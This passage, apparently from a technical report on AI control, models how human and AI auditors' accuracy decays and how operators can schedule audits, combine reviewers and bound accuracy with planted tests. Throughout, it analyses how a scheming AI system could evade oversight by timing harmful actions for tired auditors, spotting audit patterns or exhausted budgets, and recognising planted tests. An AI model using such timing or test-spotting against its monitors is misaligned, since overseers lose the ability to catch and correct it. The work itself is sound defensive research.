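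Suppose the operators audit every slot and the deterrence threshold is still 0.6. Accuracy drops below 0.6 after slot 69 and stays there for the last 31 slots. With B = 3 and L = 2, a harmful action is worth −1.5 to the system at the start of the period and +0.23 at the end. A system that knows the curve therefore waits until the end to act, and safety is 0.554. An analyst who treats the average accuracy of 0.673 as a constant would wrongly conclude that the system won't act and that safety is 1.

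The operators have to raise accuracy in the last slots. Rescheduling can't help, because coverage is already 1 in every slot. A single break that fully restores the auditor is enough if it comes between slots 31 and 69, since neither stretch of work is then long enough for accuracy to fall to 0.6. A break halfway through that restores only half of the lost accuracy leaves accuracy at 0.601 at the end, which is too close to the threshold to rely on.

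Rescheduling saves audits when the threshold is low enough for deterrence to be possible in every slot. If being caught is one and a half times as bad for the system as success is good, the threshold is 0.4. Uniform auditing then needs 73 audits to deter an action in the last slot, while the harmonic schedule deters an action in any slot with 61.

### Why safety engineers use the average

Industrial safety engineers routinely average the sawtooth curve described earlier for equipment tested at intervals, such as gas detectors and emergency valves. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) explains that IEC 61508, the international standard covering such equipment, uses the mean probability of failure over time as its measure for a safety function needed no more than once a year.

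The average is appropriate if demands arrive at random. A fire, for example, is no more likely to start the day before an annual test than the day after. But when the demand is a harmful action by an AI system that knows the schedule, the system can choose the day.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, studied six oxygen sensors, at least two of which had to work. Engineers overhauled them once a year and gave them a partial check every three months. The average probability of failure was 0.21%. By the same formula, the probability just before the annual overhaul was about 1.2%, nearly six times the average. In the running example with full coverage, the worst chance of a miss is only 1.4 times the average.

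Brissaud and colleagues then found that moving the three partial checks from months 3, 6 and 9 to roughly months 5, 8 and 10 cut the average by about 10% with no extra tests. The highest probability in the year fell further, by more than 25% according to Brissaud and colleagues, although their formula gives about 20%. As in the audit game, the improvement came from moving checks towards the part of the cycle where the system was weakest. This helped the oxygen sensors even with random demands, because each partial check cleared faults that would otherwise have accumulated. An audit, by contrast, only catches what happens in its own slot, so for random actions the operators should move audits the other way.

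Combining averages can also give the wrong result when more than one quantity changes over time. Brissaud and Oliveira warn that engineers must calculate the failure probability of the whole system at each moment and then average it, rather than combine the averages of its parts. In the audit game, every schedule with 50 audits has an average coverage of 0.5, and multiplying this by the average accuracy gives 0.336. The true chance of catching a random action is 0.330 under the harmonic schedule and 0.376 if the operators audit only the first 50 slots.

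### When perfect timing is too pessimistic

Real attackers often know less than these models assume. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that some attackers may act without making the effort to learn about security, especially if it is hard to observe. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives plainclothes police as an example of a defence that attackers may be unable to observe even if they try. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that surveillance probably wouldn't reveal the defender's full strategy, but assumes that the attacker knows it anyway, since planning for a stronger attacker may make the defence more robust.

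An AI system's timing may be limited more by opportunity than by knowledge. A system that could do serious harm only during a certain kind of task has to act when a user requests that task. Suppose that the operators audit every slot and the system gets one opportunity, at a random moment. It acts only if the catch probability at that moment is below 0.6. There is a 31% chance that the opportunity falls in the last 31 slots, where the auditor misses about 43% of harmful actions, so safety is 0.87. Safety would be 0.554 with perfect timing, and 1 if calculated from the average catch probability. With several opportunities to choose from, the system gets closer to perfect timing. The chance that at least one falls in the last 31 slots is 52% with two opportunities and 67% with three.

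Perfect timing also requires the system to be patient. If its opportunity might disappear, or the operators might replace it before the end of the period, waiting for a tired auditor risks losing the chance to act. But the system doesn't need to know the decay curve precisely. In the running example, a rough belief that auditors do worse late in a shift would be enough for it to act when the catch probability is close to its minimum.

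Operators who are unsure whether the system can time its action can assign a probability to each possibility. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* includes a similar model, in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy with a certain probability. In the audit game with 50 audits, let w be the probability that the system knows the schedule and the decay curve, and suppose that otherwise it acts at random. Of the three schedules in the table, auditing only the first 50 slots gives the highest chance of a catch if w is below about 12%, and the harmonic schedule gives the highest chance if w is above that, so uniform auditing is never the best. Few analysts could defend a value of w below 12% for a capable system, so the harmonic schedule is a sensible default even for those who think that perfect timing is unlikely.

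### Announcing the schedule

The operators can publish the harmonic schedule's probabilities c_t and lose nothing, as long as they hide the random draws that decide which actions to audit. Once an attempt is certain, the audit game is zero-sum, since the operators want to catch the action and the system wants to avoid being caught. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, a defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker observes it before choosing. The safest way to hide the draws is to hold each action until the system has committed to it and only then draw whether to audit it, because a draw that hasn't happened yet can't leak.

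Publishing the schedule can help when the schedule is strong enough to deter, because a system that underestimates unannounced coverage may act anyway. In von Stengel's description, inspector leadership relies on a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the other party can verify. In the earlier game with two periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the reward, suppose that the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one. By von Stengel's formulas, commitment then halves the inspector's expected loss, from 2/3 to 1/3 of the loss from a missed violation, and leaves the violator's expected gain unchanged.

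Committing to a schedule does not deter the system if the schedule is too weak. With 50 audits in the running example, the harmonic schedule gives a catch probability of 0.330 in every slot, below the threshold of 0.6, so announcing it only confirms to the system that acting is worthwhile. The announcement also has to be credible. If the system expects the operators to skip the late audits when they are busy, it will respond to the schedule it expects, not the published one.

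How the audits are drawn also matters. Operators who want exactly 50 audits can choose a random starting point and space the audits according to the c_t. This gives every slot the right probability in advance, but for roughly the first 45 slots an audit is never followed immediately by another, so a system that notices an audit would know that the next slot won't be audited. Separate random draws for each slot remove this pattern, because past audits then carry no information about future ones. However, the number of audits would then vary, with a standard deviation of about five, so the operators would need enough staff for about 60 audits in some periods and would use only 40 in others. If they stopped auditing whenever they reached 50, a system that kept count would know when the budget had run out.

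## Repeated attempts and several reviewers

So far the AI system has made at most one attempt and faced one auditor. With several attempts or auditors, the analyst has to multiply probabilities, and an average accuracy that gives the right answer for one attempt can give the wrong answer for two.

### Several attempts

Suppose a harmful project takes two steps and fails unless both get past the auditor, who reviews everything. The auditor's accuracy is 0.9 at one step and 0.5 at the other, and misses at the two steps are independent. The chance that both steps pass is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An analyst who uses the average accuracy of 0.7 gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which understates safety.

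The same thing happens whenever the attempts meet known, different accuracies. By the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, the product of n miss probabilities is at most the nth power of their average:

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ ≤ m̄ⁿ,

with equality only if they are all the same. The average here is over the attempts that the system actually makes. A system that can time both steps for moments when accuracy is 0.5 gets both through with probability 0.25.

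The error goes the other way if all the attempts face the same accuracy and the analyst doesn't know what it is. Suppose the auditor's accuracy is 0.9 on good days and 0.5 on bad days, and the two are equally common. Three attempts on the same day all pass with probability 0.001 on a good day and 0.125 on a bad one, which averages 0.063. Using the average accuracy of 0.7 gives 0.3³ = 0.027, less than half the true figure. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards, such as m³ for a miss probability m) is at least the function of the average. The gap widens with more attempts. Ten attempts all pass with a probability of about 1 in 2,000, while the constant model predicts about 1 in 170,000.

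The constant model fails here because each pass is evidence of a bad day. Before any attempt, the chance of a bad day is 1/2. After one pass it rises to 5/6, so the next attempt passes with probability 0.43 instead of 0.30.

With two attempts, the errors are equal and opposite. The variance of the miss probability is 0.04, so the chance that both attempts pass is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 in one case and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 in the other.

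| | Constant accuracy of 0.7 | 0.9 for one attempt, 0.5 for the other | 0.9 for both or 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Exactly one passes | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Neither passes | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

If a single pass is enough to do harm, safety is the probability of no passes, shown in the bottom row, and the conclusions reverse. The constant model overstates safety when the accuracies are known and different, and understates it when the attempts share one unknown accuracy. The expected number of passes is 0.6 in every column, but a shared unknown accuracy makes passes tend to occur together, so a day with none and a day with two are both more likely. An analyst therefore has to decide how many passes it takes to cause harm before working out whether the average overstates or understates safety.

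Operators might also withdraw the system the first time they catch it. If the system keeps trying until then, the expected number of harmful actions that get through is m/(1 − m), where m is the probability of missing a harmful action. This number is 0.43 if accuracy is constant at 0.7. If accuracy varies by day, it is 0.11 on a good day and 1 on a bad day, an average of 0.56.

When the catch probability is very low, repeated checks give little protection even if they are independent. At 13.6%, the overall block rate of Anthropic's testers, ten harmful actions in a row all pass with probability 0.23. At 5%, the rate late in their sessions, the probability is 0.60. Differences between testers raise these probabilities. If the 13.6% came from the earlier hypothetical mix of careful testers, who catch 25%, and hasty ones, who catch 3%, a randomly chosen tester would miss all ten with probability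 0.41 instead of 0.23.

### Two reviewers who tire together

The same arithmetic applies when two reviewers examine the same action and either can stop it. Suppose each reviewer has an accuracy of 0.9 for half of a shift and 0.5 for the other half, and the harmful action arrives at a random time. If the reviewers tire together, both miss it with probability 0.01 in the fresh half and 0.25 in the tired half, or 13% overall. If their shifts are offset so that one is always fresh while the other is tired, both miss it 5% of the time. The constant model, which uses the average accuracy of 0.7, gives 9% for both schedules.

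Offsetting the reviewers' shifts matters more against a system that can choose when to act. If the reviewers tire at the same time, such a system waits until they are tired and gets through 25% of the time. If their shifts are offset, oversight is equally strong throughout, and the figure stays at 5%.

The gains are smaller if accuracy declines more gently. If two reviewers follow the running example's decay curve, with a full reset every 100 slots, both miss a random action 11.6% of the time when they start together and 10.3% when one starts 50 slots after the other. Staggering them also lowers the chance that both miss at the worst moment from 20% to 16%. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) gave this reasoning for the reversed-order mammography trial, which found no benefit.

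### Items that are hard for everyone

Reviewers who never tire can still miss the same things. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, studied what happens when engineers look for faults in a program with two procedures, A and B. Each fault has its own probability of escaping A and its own probability of escaping B. For any particular fault the two procedures fail independently. For a fault chosen at random,

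P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the faults that tend to escape A also tend to escape B.

If B is a repeat of A, the covariance is the variance of A's miss rate across faults, which can't be negative. Repeating a check therefore never does better than independence predicts, and does worse unless every fault is equally hard to find. As with the auditor's bad days, this is because a fault that the first check missed is probably a hard one. If an auditor misses 10% of one half of all harmful actions and 50% of the other half, adding a second auditor with the same strengths and weaknesses leaves 13% of all harmful actions undetected, while adding one with the opposite profile leaves 5%.

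*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes identical difficulty as the worst case, so operators choosing between equally good reviewers lose nothing by choosing ones that differ from each other. It is less certain that different reviewers would miss the same problem less often than independent reviewers would. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that separately written versions of a program could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues say this may be unlikely for program versions but is more plausible for fault detection, where one procedure can target what another tends to miss. An auditor resembles a fault detector more than a program. For example, one reviewer could read an AI system's code while another checked what the code does when it runs.

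Using different agents, models and programming languages does not guarantee that AI-written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested separately written programs that varied in these ways on a million cases. It found 429 cases of coincident failure, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) gives a more positive view of language models as a cheap source of varied programs, but concludes that correlated failures remain a problem and that there is little experimental evidence on deliberately forced diversity.

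### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single cause that disables several supposedly redundant components, such as a flood that stops a pump and its backup. Their simplest model of it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. Applied to n reviewers who each miss a small share m of harmful actions, it gives

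P(all miss) ≈ β × m + ((1 − β) × m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two reviewers both miss 1.8% of harmful actions, compared with 1% under independence. Five reviewers all miss 1.0%, compared with 0.001%. Extra reviewers shrink only the second term, so the miss rate can't fall below β × m. Assuming independence causes a larger proportional error when reviewers are better. If two reviewers each miss only 1%, they both miss eleven times as many harmful actions as independence predicts.

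Incomplete coverage is a common cause of failure across reviewers, because none of them can catch an action that never reaches review. With coverage of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, a single reviewer misses 28% of harmful actions. Two reviewers miss 20.8% even if their judgments are independent, rather than the 8% obtained by squaring 28%. This is because 20 of the 28 percentage points come from actions that reach neither reviewer, which makes β about 0.71. No number of reviewers can raise the catch probability above 0.8.

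For AI auditors, researchers have measured shared errors directly, usually as a correlation ρ that is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. When errors are rare, ρ is close to β. Two reviewers with the same miss rate both miss with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If AI auditors missed harmful actions at the same rate and with the same correlation, adding a second auditor would cut misses from 8% to 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

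Adding a weaker auditor can be better than adding another strong one. Smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time in the same test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier models. Pairing one of them with a frontier auditor would cut misses to about 3.6%. However, if the weaker model also wrongly flagged a third of harmless actions and could block them by itself, the deployment would lose a third of its useful work. Majority voting limits such false alarms, but under it the three frontier models alone did slightly better than a mixed panel of eleven, with 93.3% right against 91.5%.

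A larger panel of similar models adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, all from 2024 or 2025, on whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of k is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

which came to 2.2 for the nine. With ρ at 0.39, it can't exceed 2.6 however many such judges join. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong about once in 25,000 items, and a rate of 51 in 1,000 is what two or three independent judges would produce. The formula measures how much the average of the votes varies, though, so it is only a rough guide to how often everyone misses.

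These models also fail on items that people don't find hard. Kohli attributed only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to items on which human annotators disagreed. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the items were for the open-weight models, the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. A human reviewer may therefore catch some of what a panel of AI auditors misses, even if the human is less accurate overall.

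It is less clear whether buying models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models that share a developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. In the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Operators should measure the correlation between their own auditors, because coming from different developers is poor evidence that models are independent.

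### When the second reviewer sees the first verdict

A reviewer who knows what a colleague decided may copy the decision. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict with probability s and otherwise judges independently. Both then miss with probability m × (s + (1 − s) × m), which is the correlation formula with s in place of ρ. At m = 0.1, copying a fifth of verdicts raises the pair's miss rate from 1% to 2.8%.

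In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues looked for copying in 1.1 million English mammogram screenings. Some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second reader and others showed it. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. In the model's terms, second readers copied about a sixth of the recalls they would otherwise have rejected. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time in both conditions.

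When second readers copy a recall, this mostly reduces usefulness, because doubtful cases skip the arbitration that would have settled a disagreement. Copying a clearance would reduce safety, but the recall rates are a weak test for this copying because nearly all the women whom the first reader cleared were healthy. The cancer counts are more informative. Second readers contributed 8.6% of the detected cancers when the first decision was hidden and 9.3% when it was visible, so there is no sign that seeing a clearance made them miss more cancers.

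A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe suggests the opposite. Either reader alone could recall a woman, as in an audit game where either reviewer can stop an action. The programme caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 75.5% when they could, although the number of cancers found per thousand women did not differ. The English comparison is observational, and centres that hid the decision may have differed in other ways. Their first readers also recalled fewer women, which copying by the second reader can't explain.

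A cautious analyst should assume some copying unless the reviewers enter their verdicts without seeing each other's. Hiding the first verdict takes little effort, but the software has to enforce it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* mentions that reporting systems in the UK let second readers choose to see the first reader's decision.

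## Estimating current accuracy from planted tests

All these calculations require an estimate of the auditor's accuracy, which operators can rarely get from ordinary reviews because they seldom learn whether an approved action was harmful. They can estimate it with planted tests, in which they add harmful-looking items that can do no damage to the items under review and record whether the auditor catches them, as Anthropic did with its Claude Code testers.

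### What a run of catches proves

Suppose an auditor catches 60 planted items out of 60. The true accuracy could still be below 1, since an auditor with an accuracy of 0.97 would get a perfect score 16% of the time. But an auditor with accuracy q catches n items in a row with probability qⁿ, and for n = 60 this drops to 5% at

q = 0.05^(1/60) = 0.951.

An auditor with accuracy below 0.951 would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so 0.951 is the 95% lower confidence bound. Over repeated use, this method gives a bound above the auditor's true accuracy at most 5% of the time.

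If the auditor misses some items, the lower bound is the accuracy at which it would have a 5% chance of catching at least as many items as it did. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Caught out of 60 | Share caught | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| 59 | 0.98 | 0.923 |
| 58 | 0.97 | 0.899 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.812 |

*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reviews simpler formulas that also give valid bounds, but these bounds can be too loose with small samples. One formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound of only 0.842 for 60 catches out of 60.

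Demonstrating very high accuracy takes many tests. With no misses, a bound of 0.75 takes 11 tests, 0.90 takes 29, 0.95 takes 59 and 0.99 takes 299. In the earlier example with a coverage of 0.8 and a deterrence threshold of 0.6, the critical accuracy was 0.75, so 11 tests without a miss are enough to bring the bound to that level.

### When accuracy varies between tests

The calculation above gives all 60 tests the same q, but under a decay curve q changes from test to test. The bound still holds for the average accuracy over the tests. The chance of catching everything is the product of the separate accuracies. Like the product of miss probabilities over repeated attempts, it is largest for a given average when the accuracies are all equal. So an auditor whose average accuracy is below 0.951 gets 60 out of 60 less than 5% of the time.

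Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that at the usual confidence levels the Clopper–Pearson lower bound also holds for the average catch probability when there are misses, unless the auditor catches exactly one item. The correct bound is then 0.05/n, which for 60 tests is 0.00083 instead of 0.00085. Several published papers had omitted this exception, but it makes no practical difference to an audit.

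Independence between test results matters more. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, distinguish the average accuracy in the run of tests that took place from the average over all the runs that could have taken place. These can differ when results depend on each other. For example, an auditor might catch everything on good days and half of everything on bad days, with the two equally common. If operators run all 60 tests on one day, the auditor gets a perfect score about half the time. The bound of 0.951 is then true of that day but far above the long-run average of 0.75. If operators instead run five tests on each of 12 days, the auditor gets a perfect score only about once in 2,800 runs.

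Tests also have to be spread over the shift. In the running example, tests at random times measure the auditor's average accuracy, 0.673, but accuracy is only 0.554 at the time of a well-timed harmful action. If operators plant five tests a day at random times, an average of one every two days falls in the last tenth of the shift, so collecting the 60 tests needed for a separate bound on that period takes 120 days. They could plant more tests late in the shift, though an auditor who noticed the pattern might be more alert then.

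### How far back to look

Old test results are evidence of how accurate the auditor was when the tests were run. Using only recent results leaves operators with few tests and a weak bound on accuracy. Including older results strengthens the bound, but the auditor's accuracy may have changed since then.

The best compromise depends on how fast accuracy can fall. Suppose operators run five tests a day, the auditor catches them all, and accuracy falls by at most δ a day. A window of W days contains 5W tests, and the bound on average accuracy over the window is 0.05^(1/5W), which is roughly 1 − 3/(5W), or 1 − 0.6/W. Accuracy s days ago was at most δs higher than it is now, so the window average is at most δW/2 higher than current accuracy. Subtracting this gives

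current accuracy ≥ 1 − 0.6/W − δW/2.

A longer window shrinks the sampling term, 0.6/W, and increases the drift term, δW/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/W² = δ/2, so the best window is

W = √(1.2/δ),

where the two terms are equal and the bound is 1 − √(1.2δ).

| Window (days) | Tests | Bound with no drift | Bound with δ = 0.002 | Bound with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
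| 11 | 55 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| 24 | 120 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.855 |
| 60 | 300 | 0.990 | 0.930 | 0.690 |

If accuracy can fall by 0.002 a day, the best window is about 24 days and the bound is 0.95. If it can fall by 0.01 a day, the best window is about 11 days and the bound is 0.89. Waiting longer does not improve these bounds, because it only adds older results.

More frequent tests raise the bound, but slowly. With k tests a day, the best bound is about 1 − √(6δ/k), so halving its distance from 1 takes four times as many tests. At δ = 0.01, going from 5 to 20 tests a day raises the bound from 0.89 to 0.945.

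A window twice or half the ideal length increases the shortfall by only a quarter, but a wrong δ can matter much more. An analyst who assumes a δ of 0.002 and uses a 24-day window will report 0.95, but if accuracy can fall by 0.01 a day, the same tests support only 0.855. Operators have to take δ from longer records of how fast auditors have changed. They should also fix the window before they see the results, because the 95% guarantee no longer holds if they pick the window that gives the best result.

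A perfect score is also a generous assumption. If the auditor catches 54 of 60 planted tests over 12 days, the lower bound on its average accuracy is 0.812. Allowing for drift reduces the bound to 0.80 at δ = 0.002 and to 0.75 at δ = 0.01. The 0.75 bound only just reaches the critical accuracy in the example.

Accuracy can change suddenly when operators deploy a new AI model or hand the work to a new auditor, and a limit on daily drift doesn't allow for this. After either change, operators should discard the earlier test results and start again. At five tests a day, even a perfect auditor won't get back to a bound of 0.75 until the third day.

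### Alarms for sudden changes

Other sudden changes come without notice, as when an auditor stops paying attention. A long window is slow to reveal this because older catches dilute the recent misses. Quality-control engineers detect such changes with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) alarm. It keeps a score that rises after bad results and falls after good ones but never goes below zero, so a long good record can't offset later failures.

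For example, suppose each miss adds 4 points, each catch subtracts 1, and the alarm goes off at 16. The average change per test is 4(1 − q) − q, or 4 − 5q, so the score tends to fall if accuracy is above 0.8 and rise if it is below. These weights are close to the best ones for detecting a drop in accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.67. Four misses in a row set off the alarm. The table gives the average wait for an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

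| Auditor's accuracy | Average tests until the alarm | Days at five tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 0.80 | 77 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 3 |

The first row shows the false-alarm rate for an auditor who is still performing well, and the other rows show delays. Lowering the alarm level to 12 would shorten the delay at an accuracy of 0.60 from 15 tests to 11, but false alarms would come every 70 days instead of every 250. With a coverage of 0.8, an auditor whose accuracy has dropped to 0.60 has a catch probability of 0.48, well below the deterrence threshold. The system would therefore have an average of three days in which acting was worthwhile before the operators knew about the drop.

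The alarm complements the window because, when it goes off, operators know that their older results probably describe a better auditor than the one they have now. The absence of an alarm doesn't provide a confidence bound, since an auditor at 0.70 takes five days on average to trigger it and sometimes much longer.

### Learning a reviewer's usual pattern

A model can learn how to weigh a reviewer's history instead of using a fixed window or alarm. Mou and colleagues built a system that assigns each case to either an AI classifier or a human expert. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case, uses the expert's recent right and wrong answers to help decide which of them gets the next case.

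They simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three real image annotators. Compared with a system that ignored time, tracking raised the combined accuracy of human and classifier from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the third annotator's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Tracking also helped with simulated radiologists and simulated judges of hate speech.

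Little of this gain came from watching the expert. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback on the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points, because it had already learned from training when each expert tended to do badly. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, and it added between 0.2 and 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. If an auditor has a regular daily rhythm, operators may therefore get most of the benefit from measuring the decay curve once, and may use continuing tests mainly to notice when the curve stops applying.

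Feedback helped less when it was late than when it was unreliable. For the annotator who benefited most, feedback was worth 0.36 points when it arrived immediately, 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong, and 0.15 when results arrived every ten steps. Operators should score planted tests promptly, even if that means an occasional scoring error.

The tracker estimates the expert's accuracy only from cases it sends to the expert, so if it stops sending them, it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest sending a few cases anyway, and planted tests would serve the same purpose. The tracker also gives no guaranteed lower bound, and its estimates can be misleading in unfamiliar conditions. When the work ran longer than in training and one annotator's accuracy was 10 points lower than expected, the tracking system did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time.

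### Planted items that are too easy

All these methods measure accuracy on planted items, and real harmful actions may be harder to catch. Annotators can pass planted checks even as their accuracy on other items falls, as some did in the annotation data that Mou and colleagues used. Each of 2,571 annotators labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen annotators were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first, yet nine of them passed the checks. Other annotators remained accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drop. Ten checks are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely, since the 95% lower bound on accuracy for someone who passes eight of them is 0.49.

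Airports have long used planted tests. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. Under EU rules, officers whose hit rate is too low have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 of these images. The officers considered 34% of them unrealistic, after an adjustment for the extra missed images in the sample. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

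The officers at this airport caught 88% of projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that such figures probably overestimate detection of real ones. If officers caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats they catch, since officers who do well on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. Similarly, planted tests may show that an auditor is getting worse even if they overstate the auditor's accuracy, provided the tests stay equally easy.

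Realism depended heavily on the background. Officers found fault with 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, while keeping some trays so that officers don't neglect them. In AI oversight, a planted command would presumably be more convincing inside a long, complicated task than on its own.

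Recognisable tests also shrink the effective sample. If an auditor spots 20 of 60 planted items as tests and catches those automatically, only the other 40 measure real performance. The lower bound on the catch probability then falls from 0.951 to 0.928 if the auditor catches all 60 items, and from 0.812 to 0.725 if the auditor catches 54. Operators rarely know how many tests the auditor has recognised, so they have to ask the auditor or assume a figure.

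### How tests change the auditor

Planted tests make harmful-looking items more common, which can make the auditor more willing to report them. Airports use threat projection partly for this reason and partly to give officers feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

Planted tests could substantially raise the accuracy they are meant to measure. In the 1,000-action example with a false-positive rate of 0.20, about 0.7 harmful actions a day reach the auditor among 200 harmless ones. Adding five tests a day gives the auditor about 5.7 items to catch, eight times as many. Suppose the auditor has a d′ of 2.56, catches 78% of harmful items without tests, and adjusts to the new frequency in the way that is optimal under signal detection theory. It then catches 94% of harmful items, but the share of harmless items it blocks rises from 4% to 17%. The improvement in accuracy is real while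 the tests continue. If the operators test intensively before deployment and then stop, accuracy falls back to 78% and they have no way to see the drop.

Tests also take up the auditor's time. When the auditor in that example has 300 minutes for 40 flagged items, adding five tests cuts the time per item from 7.5 minutes to 6.7 and lowers the catch probability from 0.48 to 0.47. Adding twenty tests gives a tighter bound but lowers the catch probability substantially, to 0.43. An automated checker can easily take thousands of tests, which nearly eliminates its sampling error. The main uncertainty is then whether the tests resemble real harmful actions.

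### Paying for planted catches

Planted items can also give reviewers a reason to check carefully. In what Yin and colleagues call sentinel auditing, the operator turns each item into a planted one with probability ρ and pays the reviewer a bonus b for handling a planted item correctly. The reviewer knows ρ and b but not which items are planted, so they must choose how carefully to check each item before finding out.

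In the simple model from the workload section, where accuracy q requires q²/2 in effort, the auditor chooses q = ρb. This choice doesn't depend on the rate of real harmful actions, so the incentive remains even if they almost never happen. With ρ = 0.05, an accuracy of 0.9 requires a bonus of 18. The auditor earns this bonus about once every 22 items, for an expected cost of 0.81 per item. Paying for correct decisions instead would require a reward of 250 for almost every item if 0.36% of them were harmful.

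An auditor who blocked everything would also collect every bonus. Yin and colleagues avoid this because their reviewers have to supply the right answer, not just reject the AI's. Operators who only ask auditors to approve or block also need to penalize them for blocking harmless items.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted items. Operators can alter the AI's output to introduce an error, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave recognisable traces. They can also reuse real errors that reviewers have corrected in the past, which makes the planted items realistic. For seriously harmful actions, however, there may be very few past examples, and a reviewer who has seen them before will recognise them.

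The scheme can still work if the auditor recognizes some planted items, because effort on each remaining item depends on the chance that it is planted. Suppose the auditor can recognize a fifth of planted items at a glance. The chance that any other item is planted falls from 0.05 to about 0.04, and accuracy on real harmful actions falls from 0.90 to 0.73. Measured accuracy on planted items would be 0.78, since the auditor catches all the recognized ones. In a simulation with a similar loss of incentive, Yin and colleagues found that their method still outperformed schemes without planted items. They tested it only on simulated workers who respond to pay as the theory predicts, so it is unknown how much a bonus would improve a real auditor's accuracy.

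## How the trade-off between safety and usefulness changes

Once operators have measured how quickly an auditor's accuracy falls, they can decide how often the auditor should rest. In the running example, suppose a full reset takes ten slots and the AI system pauses during it, so no action goes ahead without review. With sessions of R slots, the system works R/(R + 10) of the time. If review reduces usefulness only through these breaks, this fraction is the system's usefulness.

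| Session length (slots) | Working-time share | Accuracy if constant | Average accuracy, full reset | Worst accuracy, full reset | Worst accuracy, half reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.529 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.753 | 0.647 | 0.590 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.815 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 0.777 |

With full coverage, the worst accuracy is the chance of catching a well-timed action, and the average accuracy is the chance of catching one at a random working moment.

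### Reading the frontier

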